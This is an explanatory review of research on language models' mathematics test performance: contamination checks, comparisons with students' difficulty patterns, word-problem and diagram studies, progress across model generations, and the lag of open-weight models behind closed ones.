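Altered problems can also reveal contamination, since a model that has merely memorised 55 as the answer to the pearl problem will fail when the numbers change. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The parameterised version has 13 girls and 54 pearls, which gives C(66, 12), or about 4.9 trillion, ways to share them out. The marker accepted formulas, so a student could stop there, but GPT-4 Turbo sometimes set up the right calculation and then made a mistake working it out. A lower score on renumbered problems is good evidence of memorisation only if the new numbers are about as easy to work with as the old ones.

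Researchers can also write entirely new problems in the style of an old test. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the old problems and can solve a share s of problems it hasn't seen. If the two sets are equally hard, its expected scores are:

old score = c + (1 − c)s

new score = s

A model that scores 90% on the old set and 75% on the new one would have memorised 60% of the old problems, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. A drop of 15 points can therefore indicate extensive memorisation. But if a model scores 98% on new problems, the drop can't exceed two points even if it has memorised the whole old test. Comparing old and new scores is therefore a weaker way to detect contamination as models improve, although contamination also distorts their scores less.

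The best-known early results concern GSM8K, the collection of school-level word problems. Nikolaiev and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people wrote new problems of similar style and difficulty, and models did significantly worse on them. In another 2024 study, researchers turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Models' scores varied noticeably between versions of the same question.

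Translation also changes a problem's wording but not its mathematics. In *M3Kang*, Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) used 1,747 problems from Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest that more than six million school students enter each year. They translated the problems by computer, discarded translations that failed a quality check, and tested models in 16 languages.

| Model | English | Languages with little text online |
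|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 (open-weight) | 50.5% | 24.8% |

Kimi's scores fell to near the 20% expected from guessing, while Gemini's barely changed. The mathematics stayed the same, so the change of language probably caused Kimi's drop. Gemini's stable scores show that it didn't depend on English wording, but they don't rule out contamination, because a model that reads both languages well could recognise a translated problem.

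New competitions are better evidence that the strongest models can solve problems without having memorised the answers. Balunovic and colleagues found that the best models did well on hard new contests such as the 2025 CMIMC, which is run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. The models with perfect scores at the 2026 IMO can't have memorised the solutions either, because the problems were new.

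### Comparing which questions are hard

A researcher can also leave the problems alone and compare the order of difficulty for models and for students. In this invented test, the students and both models average 60%:

| Item | Students | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The researcher ranks the items from easiest to hardest for each solver and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

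ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Model A has the same order as the students, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. For Model B, the differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Model A's results look like those of a typical student, while Model B fails on a medium-difficulty question and does well on a hard one.

Real results on mathematics are often closer to Model B. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 1,385 SAT mathematics questions to 21 models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much weaker Llama 2. They treated the models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for that class. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 with the questions' difficulty for real students. Student difficulty was recorded at just three levels (easy, medium and hard), but that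 alone can't explain the low correlation, because perfect agreement would still give about 0.94 with three equal groups.

In *RIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make problems harder for models, the corresponding correlation was about 0.52, but human difficulty was based on ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, rather than students' results. As the college algebra study also showed, some models have difficulty with roughly the same questions as students, but a good score doesn't guarantee this similarity.

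Models are not much better at judging difficulty when researchers ask them directly. Li and colleagues showed each model the SAT questions with their answers and asked how hard they were. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.41 with how hard the questions were for students, with GPT-5 at 0.25 and the older GPT-4o at 0.55. Telling a model to solve the questions as a weak student hardly changed its score, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. Acquaye and colleagues also found that models judge difficulty poorly when asked directly. Their simulated classrooms estimated it better, probably because the models that worked best in them were weaker and made more mistakes of their own.

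### Comparisons in other subjects

Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models, though not on mathematics. The models answered NAEP questions in reading, US history and economics, and Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the four answer letters, averaged over four orders of the options, which is a more sensitive measure than whether the answer was right or wrong. A model that behaved like a group of students would give the correct answer a higher probability on questions that more students got right.

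Most models put nearly all the probability on one option, so Säuberli and colleagues raised the temperature to spread it out. For example, a model that gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% at temperature 1 gives them about 60%, 13%, 13% and 13% at temperature 3. They chose the temperature at which the probabilities best matched the students' answers to the same questions, which favored the models as much as possible.

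The correlations between the models' probabilities and students' answers were mostly weak. They were highest on the easiest Cambridge tests, between 0.32 and 0.56, and some on grade 4 history questions were negative. The correlations were no stronger for larger models. Almost no model predicted the spread of students' answers better than a simple rule that gave the right answer the same probability on every question and split the rest equally among the wrong answers. The models' probabilities were therefore little use for predicting which wrong answers students would choose.

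Song and Hong found that model responses can also mislead test designers by being too consistent. In their survey of digital skills, the answers a language model gave for invented people had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.94. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a person's answers to different questions agree, and designers usually welcome a value that high. But on 12 of the 14 questions, the language model's answers were more predictable than the Rasch model implies. The survey had no right or wrong answers, but responses to a mathematics test can also look highly reliable because they lack the irregularities of real people's answers.

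### Children's mistakes on word problems

A correlation shows whether models and students find the same items hard, but not why. Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested specific causes in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*. They took three effects that education researchers had found in children and generated 500 pairs of new word problems for each effect. As far as possible, the two problems in a pair differed only in the feature being tested.

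The wording of a problem affects how well children do. Suppose we know how many stamps Mia has and want to know how many Dan has. Children do better with "Dan has 4 fewer stamps than Mia" than with "Mia has 4 more stamps than Dan". Both sentences call for subtraction, but "more" in the second suggests addition. Children also find it easier to work out how many stamps Mia has left after giving away 4 than to compare two people's collections, even when the arithmetic is the same. Finally, they make more mistakes when a calculation involves carrying or borrowing.

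The table shows the results for two models that worked step by step.

| Version of the problem | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Wording suggests the right operation | 82.8% | 90.4% |
| Wording suggests the wrong operation | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| Someone gives or receives objects | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Comparison between people | 76.2% | 91.4% |
| No carrying | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Carrying | 95.8% | 99.6% |

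The wording effect was statistically significant in 20 of 23 combinations of model and prompt. Most models also did worse on comparisons. Working step by step raised most scores on these two tests but often widened the gaps. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, for example, the gap due to wording grew from 3 points to 22.

Carrying made a significant difference in only one combination. GPT-4 Turbo was too close to full marks for an effect to show, but that doesn't explain the other results. The small model Mistral 7B was far from full marks, yet without step-by-step working it did about as well on sums with carrying (72.0% correct) as on those without (72.4%).

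Opedal and colleagues think the training text is the most likely explanation for the shared effects, because people write word problems and may prefer the forms they find easier. In three public collections of word problems, they found 18 comparisons, 15 with helpful wording and 3 with misleading wording, and estimated that there were about 260 problems about giving or receiving. Carrying is hard for children partly because they have to hold a digit in memory while they continue the sum, and a model may not have the same limitation.

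The researchers didn't give their problems to children, so they could compare only whether each effect was present, not how large it was. The models are also old, and newer ones may not show the effects. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that similar mistakes have similar causes. A child may choose the wrong operation because rearranging the sentence takes an extra step, while a model may do so because it has seen few such sentences. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) argues that models have perfected students' habit of solving word problems without making sense of them.

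### Problems with diagrams

The largest differences between models and children have come from problems with pictures. In *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested models on all 840 problems from the US Math Kangaroo contests of 2020 to 2024. Nearly 30,000 children took the contests each year and averaged about 64% correct, while none of the models tested reached an average of 50%.

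Models also tended to do better on the tests for older children. GPT-4o scored about 42% on the tests for grades 1 and 2 and 50% on those for grades 11 and 12. Cherian and colleagues found this surprising, since people learn to solve simple problems before hard ones. But the tests for younger children contain many more pictures, and separating the problems with pictures from those without changes the result.

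| Grades | Problems with pictures | GPT-4o, with pictures | GPT-4o, text only | Children, with pictures | Children, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 36% | 92% | 68% | 65% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 30% | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 31% | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 38% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 32% | 56% | 71% | 67% |
| 11–12 | 49% | 33% | 66% | 65% | 66% |

GPT-4o's scores on picture problems hardly varied by grade, and its scores on text-only problems were highest on the papers for the youngest children. If the papers for grades 1 and 2 had contained the same mix of picture and text-only problems as those for grades 11 and 12, it would have scored about 65% on them. This estimate is rough because the grade 1 and 2 papers had only 13 text-only problems. But GPT-4o scored higher on the harder papers because of their mix of picture and text-only problems, not because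 it was better at advanced mathematics than at simple mathematics.

Models already did well on text-only problems in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, which couldn't read images, solved all of those for grades 1 to 4 and at least 84% in every other grade group.

Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and more than 68,000 students, aged 10 to 18, who took the 2024 contest in Catalonia. The tests cover eight levels, and the table gives the percentile rank each model would have had at four of them when tested in English.

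| Model | Level 0 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 7 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 47.3 | 73.8 | 95.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 61.8 | 89.4 | 61.8 |

All four models did worst, relative to students, at the lowest level, where more of the problems have figures. The students did better on problems with figures than on text-only ones, while the models did worse. The type of figure also matters. At low levels, the difficult part is often seeing what the picture shows. At higher levels, the text tends to describe the figure, so a model can sometimes solve the problem from the words alone. According to Torres-Camps and colleagues, *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which also used Kangaroo problems, likewise found that models made too little use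 of diagrams.

Both research teams report little relation between how hard problems were for children and how hard they were for models. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.27 in the US data and from −0.57 to 0.92 in the Catalan data. The Catalan data had only about 14 problems per level, however, so chance alone could easily produce values between −0.5 and 0.5. For the four models in the table, the correlations averaged over the eight levels lie between −0.12 and 0.08, which rules out strong agreement but not a weak relationship.

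Pictures made problems easier for the Catalan students and harder for the models, which probably lowers these correlations too. The correlation could be higher among text-only problems. Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that models and students may reason in fundamentally different ways, but the same pattern could appear if models reasoned about text much as students do and were bad at reading diagrams.

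### When there are too few errors to compare

As models improve, they make fewer errors that researchers can compare with students' errors. For 54.6% of the SAT questions in Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of the models (19, 20 or all 21) answered correctly. Under the Rasch model, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, so these questions share just three difficulty values. They include 32% of the questions in the hardest third for students.

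Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 questions right and misses only the one that is hardest for students. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the students' is only 0.38, because the model's scores on the other 19 questions are tied. If it instead misses only the easiest question for students, the correlation is −0.38, so the sign depends on a single error.

GPT-5 scored 92.4% on the SAT questions, while QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that is generally much weaker, scored 95.3%. Some of GPT-5's few errors may therefore come from faulty questions or the format of its answers rather than from the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues warn that difficulty estimates are especially unreliable for easy questions, which nearly every simulated student gets right. They also cite a study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national test.

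Models make more errors on harder problems, but those problems are useful for comparison only if students can solve some of them. In 2024, both groups got some of the Combi-Puzzles problems wrong, with scores of 70% and 78%. Problems hard enough for the best models of 2026 would probably have to be at olympiad level or beyond, where most students would score close to zero. Answer probabilities like those that Säuberli and colleagues used could help, because they can differ between questions even when a model answers all of them correctly.

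### How much different errors matter

Cherian and colleagues take the differences as a sign that models don't reason as people do. People learn mathematics in stages, so someone who can solve problems for 17-year-olds can almost always solve those for 7-year-olds. The researchers suspect that models depend more on how closely a problem resembles their training examples. Their argument is strongest for problems with pictures, where models that did well on advanced tests didn't always do well on simple ones.

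For problems like those researchers have already tested, people who care mainly about a model's abilities can fairly argue that its process doesn't matter if its answers are reliably right. A pocket calculator can add, even though it doesn't struggle with carrying as children do. But users also want to know how a model will do on problems nobody has tried, and for that they need to know whether success on hard problems predicts success on easy ones.

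On text-only mathematics, models mostly succeed on the problems that students find easy. In Li and colleagues' study, at least half the models solved each question in the easiest third, with about 1% of questions as exceptions. A single model can still fail on a very simple problem, as GPT-4 Turbo did on the one about the knight's seven horses, though that model is now several generations old.

A failure doesn't always show that an ability is missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, points out that people also make systematic mistakes on tasks they are able to do, and argues that some of models' failures may be similar. GPT-4 Turbo's results fit this view. It lost 18 points when the wording suggested the wrong operation, but got 99.6% of three-digit sums right in a separate test, so its weakness was in interpreting the sentence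 rather than in arithmetic.

For test designers who want to replace students with models, a model's errors matter more than its score. The designers need to know which questions 12-year-olds will get wrong and which wrong answers those students will choose, and they can't learn either from a model that is reliably right.

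## What differences between model generations and families show

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 76% of a set of US school questions correctly, and in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 94% of the mathematics questions from Brazilian entrance exams. These figures don't show how much OpenAI's models improved, because the tests were different. To measure improvement, a researcher has to give several models the same questions under the same conditions and mark the answers the same way. Even then, a newer model can score lower than an older one, as GPT-4 did against GPT-3.5 in the college algebra study.

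### Five OpenAI models on 287 word problems

Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. They first reviewed the word problems that 213 studies from before 2025 had given to language models. These studies, 170 of them from 2024, used 84 collections of problems. GSM8K appeared in 146 studies, and SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic problems with varied wording, appeared in 64. Only three studies used classic problems from research on how people learn mathematics.

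The popular collections consist mostly of standard problems, which a solver can answer by doing arithmetic with the given numbers and ignoring the setting. Some are so predictable that a solver doesn't need the question. When researchers deleted the questions from two older collections, the models of the time still correctly answered between 60% and 80% of the problems.

In other problems, the setting changes the answer. Suppose Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants 1-metre planks. The total length is 10 metres, but he can cut only two 1-metre planks from each one, so he gets eight. If he had bought four 2.5-litre containers of water, he could have filled ten 1-litre bottles.

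Strohmaier and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models on 287 problems. They drew 100 at random from GSM8K and 100 from SVAMP, and added 39 classic problems in which the setting matters. The other 48 came from mathematics education and included 20 published PISA problems and 20 new versions with the same mathematics in a different setting. Each model answered every problem five times, after being told only that it was solving a mathematical word problem. Strohmaier marked all 7,175 answers by hand. The table shows the share of acceptable answers.

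| Problem set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| SVAMP | 78.6% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Mathematics education | 79.2% | 84.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Classic problems | 51.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

o3 got the perfect score on the education problems, solving all the PISA problems and all the new versions every time. The average 15-year-old solved 41% of the PISA problems. GPT-5 gave an unacceptable answer in five of its 240 attempts at the education problems. The published PISA problems were probably in the models' training data, but o3 did equally well on the new versions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

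On SVAMP, o3 scored slightly below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found that 26 of the 100 SVAMP problems were unrealistic or impossible. Since o3 solved every standard problem on every attempt, it must have lost marks only on those 26. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean it was worse at arithmetic.

The results by type of problem show more clearly where the models differed:

| Type | Problems | Example | Result |
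|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | Sharing 36 cookies equally among 4 bags | The models solved between 86% and 100% |
| Contextual | 27 | Steve's planks | Answers that took account of the setting rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3 |
| Weird but solvable | 20 | Counting the female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands | The models mostly calculated without comment |
| Non-sensical | 27 | Working out a captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on the ship | Each model declined to answer about a third of the time, and o3 simply calculated an answer 29% of the time |

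### Whether models make sense of the situation

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that the models have mastered a superficial way of solving word problems. Students who solve a word problem properly first picture the situation and then decide which mathematics fits it, while those who want to save effort take the numbers and a keyword such as "more" and write down a calculation. The researchers think that language models always use the second method, because they predict a solution from the text one word fragment at a time and have no experience of real objects such as planks to check it against. Training adds to the problem, since most published word problems have a single numerical answer and very few call for the solver to say that there isn't one.

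Some of the results fit this argument. The newest models gave acceptable answers to about 98% of the GSM8K problems but only about 80% of the classic ones. o3 once calculated someone's savings over a harvest season of 1,181 weeks without remarking that this is more than 22 years. Another problem asks how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope someone must tie together to stretch between two poles 12 metres apart. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, but the knots use up some rope, so 8 pieces are too few. The five models made 25 attempts, and only one, by GPT-5, succeeded.

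The contextual problems are evidence against the strongest form of the argument. A model that always ignored the setting would fail nearly all of them, but o3 handled 85% correctly. For example, it predicted that a shop would sell almost no Christmas cards in the three months after December, because people stop buying them. All five models produce text one fragment at a time, so that alone can't explain why o3 did so much better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

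A model that gives a wrong answer may still have noticed that the problem makes no sense. GPT-4.1 wrote that a person with −3 peaches was "unusual, but let's continue as per the math". In a 1980 French study, 78% of first- and second-graders also gave a number for the captain's age. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that such pupils may know the answer is absurd but think that a mathematics lesson requires one. The same explanation could apply to a model that has just been told it is solving a mathematical word problem.

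The researchers expect that prompts or training that encouraged models to consider the real world would improve their scores. A simple experiment could repeat the non-sensical problems with a warning that some problems have no solution, and mix in sound problems to catch models that reject too much. If the models then rejected almost all the non-sensical problems and few of the sound ones, their earlier answers probably followed the convention that test problems have solutions. If they still calculated the captain's age, the sense-making argument would be much stronger. The results so far show that these models often failed to check whether a problem made sense, but not that they were unable to.

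### An algorithms exam at the University of Bucharest

Strohmaier and colleagues didn't give their problems to students, but *From Struggle (06-2024) to Mastery (02-2025) LLMs Conquer Advanced Algorithm Exams* (Dumitran, Moroianu and Alexe, 2025) has student results for an exam in advanced algorithms, a subject between mathematics and computer science. The exam has 11 problems, many about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each model received the whole exam in a single prompt, and the course instructor marked its answers.

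The researchers report that models more than six months old ranked in the bottom 40% of the class, while those from January and February 2025 consistently ranked in the top 15%. The table shows ten of the models. The percentile ranks are for the English translation, although the students took the exam in Romanian.

| Model | Release | Grade in English | Percentile rank | Grade in Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
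| o3-mini | January 2025 | 86.6 | 98 | 81.7 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 73.5 | 89 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 72.3 | 88 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 58.0 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | October 2024 | 53.7 | 53 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49.5 | 40 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 45.0 | 28 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 36.5 | 15 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 29.0 | 4 | 31.0 |
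| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | 27.0 | 4 | 34.0 |

The claim about the older models is correct, but the one about the newer models is too strong. Dumitran and colleagues give percentile ranks for six models from January and February 2025, and only three are in the top 15%. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max were as new as o3-mini but ranked in the bottom third. Release date was therefore a useful guide to a model's rank only within some families. DeepSeek's servers were overloaded during the test, which made DeepSeek-R1 hard to use and may have lowered its score.

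The language of the exam also mattered. In Romanian, GPT-4o would have ranked near the bottom of the class and Gemini 2.0 Pro at about the 88th percentile. On average, models released since September 2024 led the older ones by 31 points in Romanian and 21 in English. About a third of the improvement on the Romanian exam may therefore reflect better Romanian rather than better knowledge of algorithms. Most of that third comes from two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B.

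Percentile ranks also exaggerate differences in the middle of the class. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro are 13 marks and 36 percentile points apart, while o1 and o3-mini are about 13 marks but only 9 percentile points apart. The rank of a model near the middle could easily change a lot by chance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 50 on four of its five attempts at the exam but 77 on the other, which would have put it near the 90th percentile.

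### University physics over five generations

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) covers model families over a longer period. Researchers at University College London tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025 on undergraduate physics and marked the answers by hand. Each model answered each of its questions three times. The earlier models took 30 questions and the later ones took 18 of those, so small differences between the two groups in the table may come from the choice of questions.

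| Model | Questions | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 85.2% | 85.1% | 55.7% |
| o1 | 30 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
| o3-mini | 30 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 96.2% | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
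| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

Electromagnetism had the most room for improvement, much of it on one question with a circuit diagram. The solver had to see how the resistors were connected before applying the usual laws for currents and voltages. All the models from 2024 scored between 12% and 15% on this question because they put resistors on the wrong branches or invented junctions. The physics was not especially hard, but the question carried 11 of the 88 marks in electromagnetism, so it accounted for nearly half of the marks that o1 lost in the subject.

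Donaldson and colleagues later wrote 15 questions that could be solved only by reading a diagram. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics. GPT-4o scored between 81% and 87%, and this time it made some progress on the same circuit. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had improved the model's ability to read images without changing the model's name. Comparisons between generations therefore need the date of each test as well as the name of the model.

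The quantum mechanics test had become too easy to compare the newest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model from June 2025, scored 100%, while the later and larger Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.3%. The difference is a few marks over three attempts, so it is no reason to think the newer model was worse.

### Why percentage points mislead near the ceiling

A gain of nine percentage points eliminates a much larger share of a model's mistakes near the top of a scale than in the middle. Improving from 50% to 59% reduces the number of mistakes per 100 questions from 50 to 41, while improving from 90% to 99% reduces it from 10 to 1.

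Log-odds take account of this. If p is the share of correct answers, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). For the two gains above:

ln(0.59/0.41) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.36

ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.40

On the log-odds scale, the second gain is more than six times as large as the first. In the Rasch model, a change in log-odds equals the change in ability if all the questions are equally difficult.

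The same conversion changes the picture of progress on word problems. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini was 12.4 points ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, and o3 was only 3.6 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini. In log-odds, the two steps are almost equal, at 1.39 and 1.31. Comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-5 gives an even more striking result:

| Problems | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
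| GSM8K | 82.6% | 98.0% | 15.4 | 2.33 |
| Classic problems | 51.3% | 80.0% | 28.7 | 1.33 |

The models improved more on the classic problems, where the setting matters, when measured in percentage points, but more on the mostly standard problems of GSM8K when measured in log-odds. The log-odds result gives some support to Strohmaier and colleagues' view that progress has been greater on problems that don't require making sense of a situation.

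But log-odds also magnify small errors near the ceiling, so the only real solution is a harder test. On a test of 100 questions, one extra correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 if the model had 50 right, and by 0.70 if it had 98 right. The few remaining mistakes may also come from flawed questions. On GSM8K, o3 gave seven unacceptable answers in 500 attempts, all to the five nonstandard problems.

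Changing the test creates a new difficulty, because older models may never take the new one. The MathArena team retires old models as well as old tests, and uses item response theory to estimate the missing results. Using this method, *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the average score across its tests at 84% in May 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, a gain of about 1.9 in log-odds. Some of the scores behind that gain are estimates.

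### What can lie behind a gain

A developer rarely changes only one thing between generations. A new model may reason better or spend longer on each problem. It may also use a calculator or a program, read formulas and diagrams more accurately, or have seen the questions in training. Any of these can raise its score, but they have different implications for how well the model will do on other problems.

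Reasoning training made a large difference. Balunovic and colleagues found that scores on the HMMT competition rose sharply when o1 and similar models appeared. But reasoning models also write much longer solutions than earlier models, so the rise reflects both training and extra computation. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on fraction problems with its long reasoning switched on. Its weights were the same in both modes, so the improvement didn't come from further training.

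Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in autumn 2026, helps separate the effects of early and late training. Moonshot describes it on its Kimi website as Kimi K3 with far more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. This gain can't come from a new round of pre-training, but it could come partly from longer answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model wrote 150 million word fragments in Artificial Analysis' set of general tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million.

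To separate better training from longer computation, a researcher could give the older and newer models the same limit on how much they may write, and repeat the test at several limits. If the newer model led at every limit, it would be making better use of the same space. If its lead appeared only without a limit, the extra length would probably be responsible. The two causes can also depend on each other, as in this invented example:

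| Model | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 50% |
| Newer | 50% | 80% |

The total gain is 40 points. Starting from the older model with short reasoning, new training adds 10 points and longer reasoning then adds 30. If longer reasoning comes first, it adds 10 points and new training then adds 30. There is no single answer to how much each contributed, because longer reasoning helps the newer model much more than the older one.

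The effect of tools is easier to separate, since a researcher can switch them off. Balunovic and colleagues let models write and run programs for problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by coding. GPT-5 solved 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5%, a much larger difference than on the AIME, where they scored 95.0% and 87.5% without tools. The Project Euler problems are harder, but they also test programming, so researchers would need to run the models again without tools to show how much of GPT-5's lead came from mathematics.

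To test reading, a researcher can present the same problem in two forms. In the physics study, each model would receive the circuit once as a picture and once as a list of every connection. If the older models did as well as the newer ones when they had the list, the newer models' advantage was in reading the picture. The same method works for formulas, which a model can receive as an image or as typed text.

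To test whether contamination explains the newer model's lead, researchers can check whether the lead is just as large on new problems of the same difficulty. Rewriting published problems, as Strohmaier and colleagues did with PISA, takes less work but is a weaker check, because a model may still solve a reworded problem with a method learned from the original.

Some apparent gains come from how the models were tested rather than from the models themselves. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that wrong settings or a badly configured tool can make a model look weaker than it is. The MathArena team therefore tries to reproduce the developer's results before publishing a score, and looks for an explanation if it can't.

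### How far open-weight models are behind

Model families also differ at any one time, and the most closely watched difference is between the best open-weight and closed models. It can be measured as a gap, which is the difference between their scores today, or as a lag, which is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, in points and in time, from a general index of AI capability that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which was 31 points behind the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was about three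 months.

When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, although Kimi's score stayed the same. The gap in scores changes only when someone releases a better model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lag is longer.

The gap in points depends on both the lag in months and the speed of progress. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models were three months and 7 points behind closed models on its own general index. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months and 8 points. Both estimates imply progress of about two points a month. If closed models began to improve by four points a month, the same four-month lag would mean a gap of 16 points.

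How long the lag is depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Estimated lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka's comparison, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |
| First Proof's research problems, October 2026 | More than 9 months |

The figures for public and private tests come from *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests of various abilities. The difference may exist because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. The private tests might also happen to measure abilities in which these models are weaker.

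A general index is only a rough guide to mathematics, because a model can be ahead in one subject and behind in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 166 overall, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag therefore doesn't show that it is three months behind in mathematics, especially since Moonshot says the model improved mainly in coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

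The gap between closed and open-weight models has often looked small on mathematics tests that count only final answers. Balunovic and colleagues report that in 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four competitions and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 89.3%. The gap was much larger on proofs. At that year's IMO, GPT-5 earned 16.0 points and DeepSeek-R1 earned 2.9, although DeepSeek-R1 was a few months older and wasn't the best open-weight model by the end of the year.

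The same pattern appeared in the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-v4-Pro by 16 percentage points on final-answer problems and by 38 on the USAMO proofs. The lead on final answers was also smaller in log-odds (1.3 versus 3.6), so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference.

The clearest results from late 2026 are on research problems. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems, while a system built on Kimi K3 solved none. First Proof reports that the reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That implies the Kimi system was more than nine months behind the leading models, a far longer lag than the general indexes suggest. The Kimi system cost about $2,000 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so it probably did not fail for lack of computing power.

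The test covered only one open-weight model in one harness, and a better harness might have produced some correct proofs. It took place three weeks before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, whose extra training may have narrowed the gap. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, because problems hard enough for the best closed systems show very little about how open-weight ones fail.
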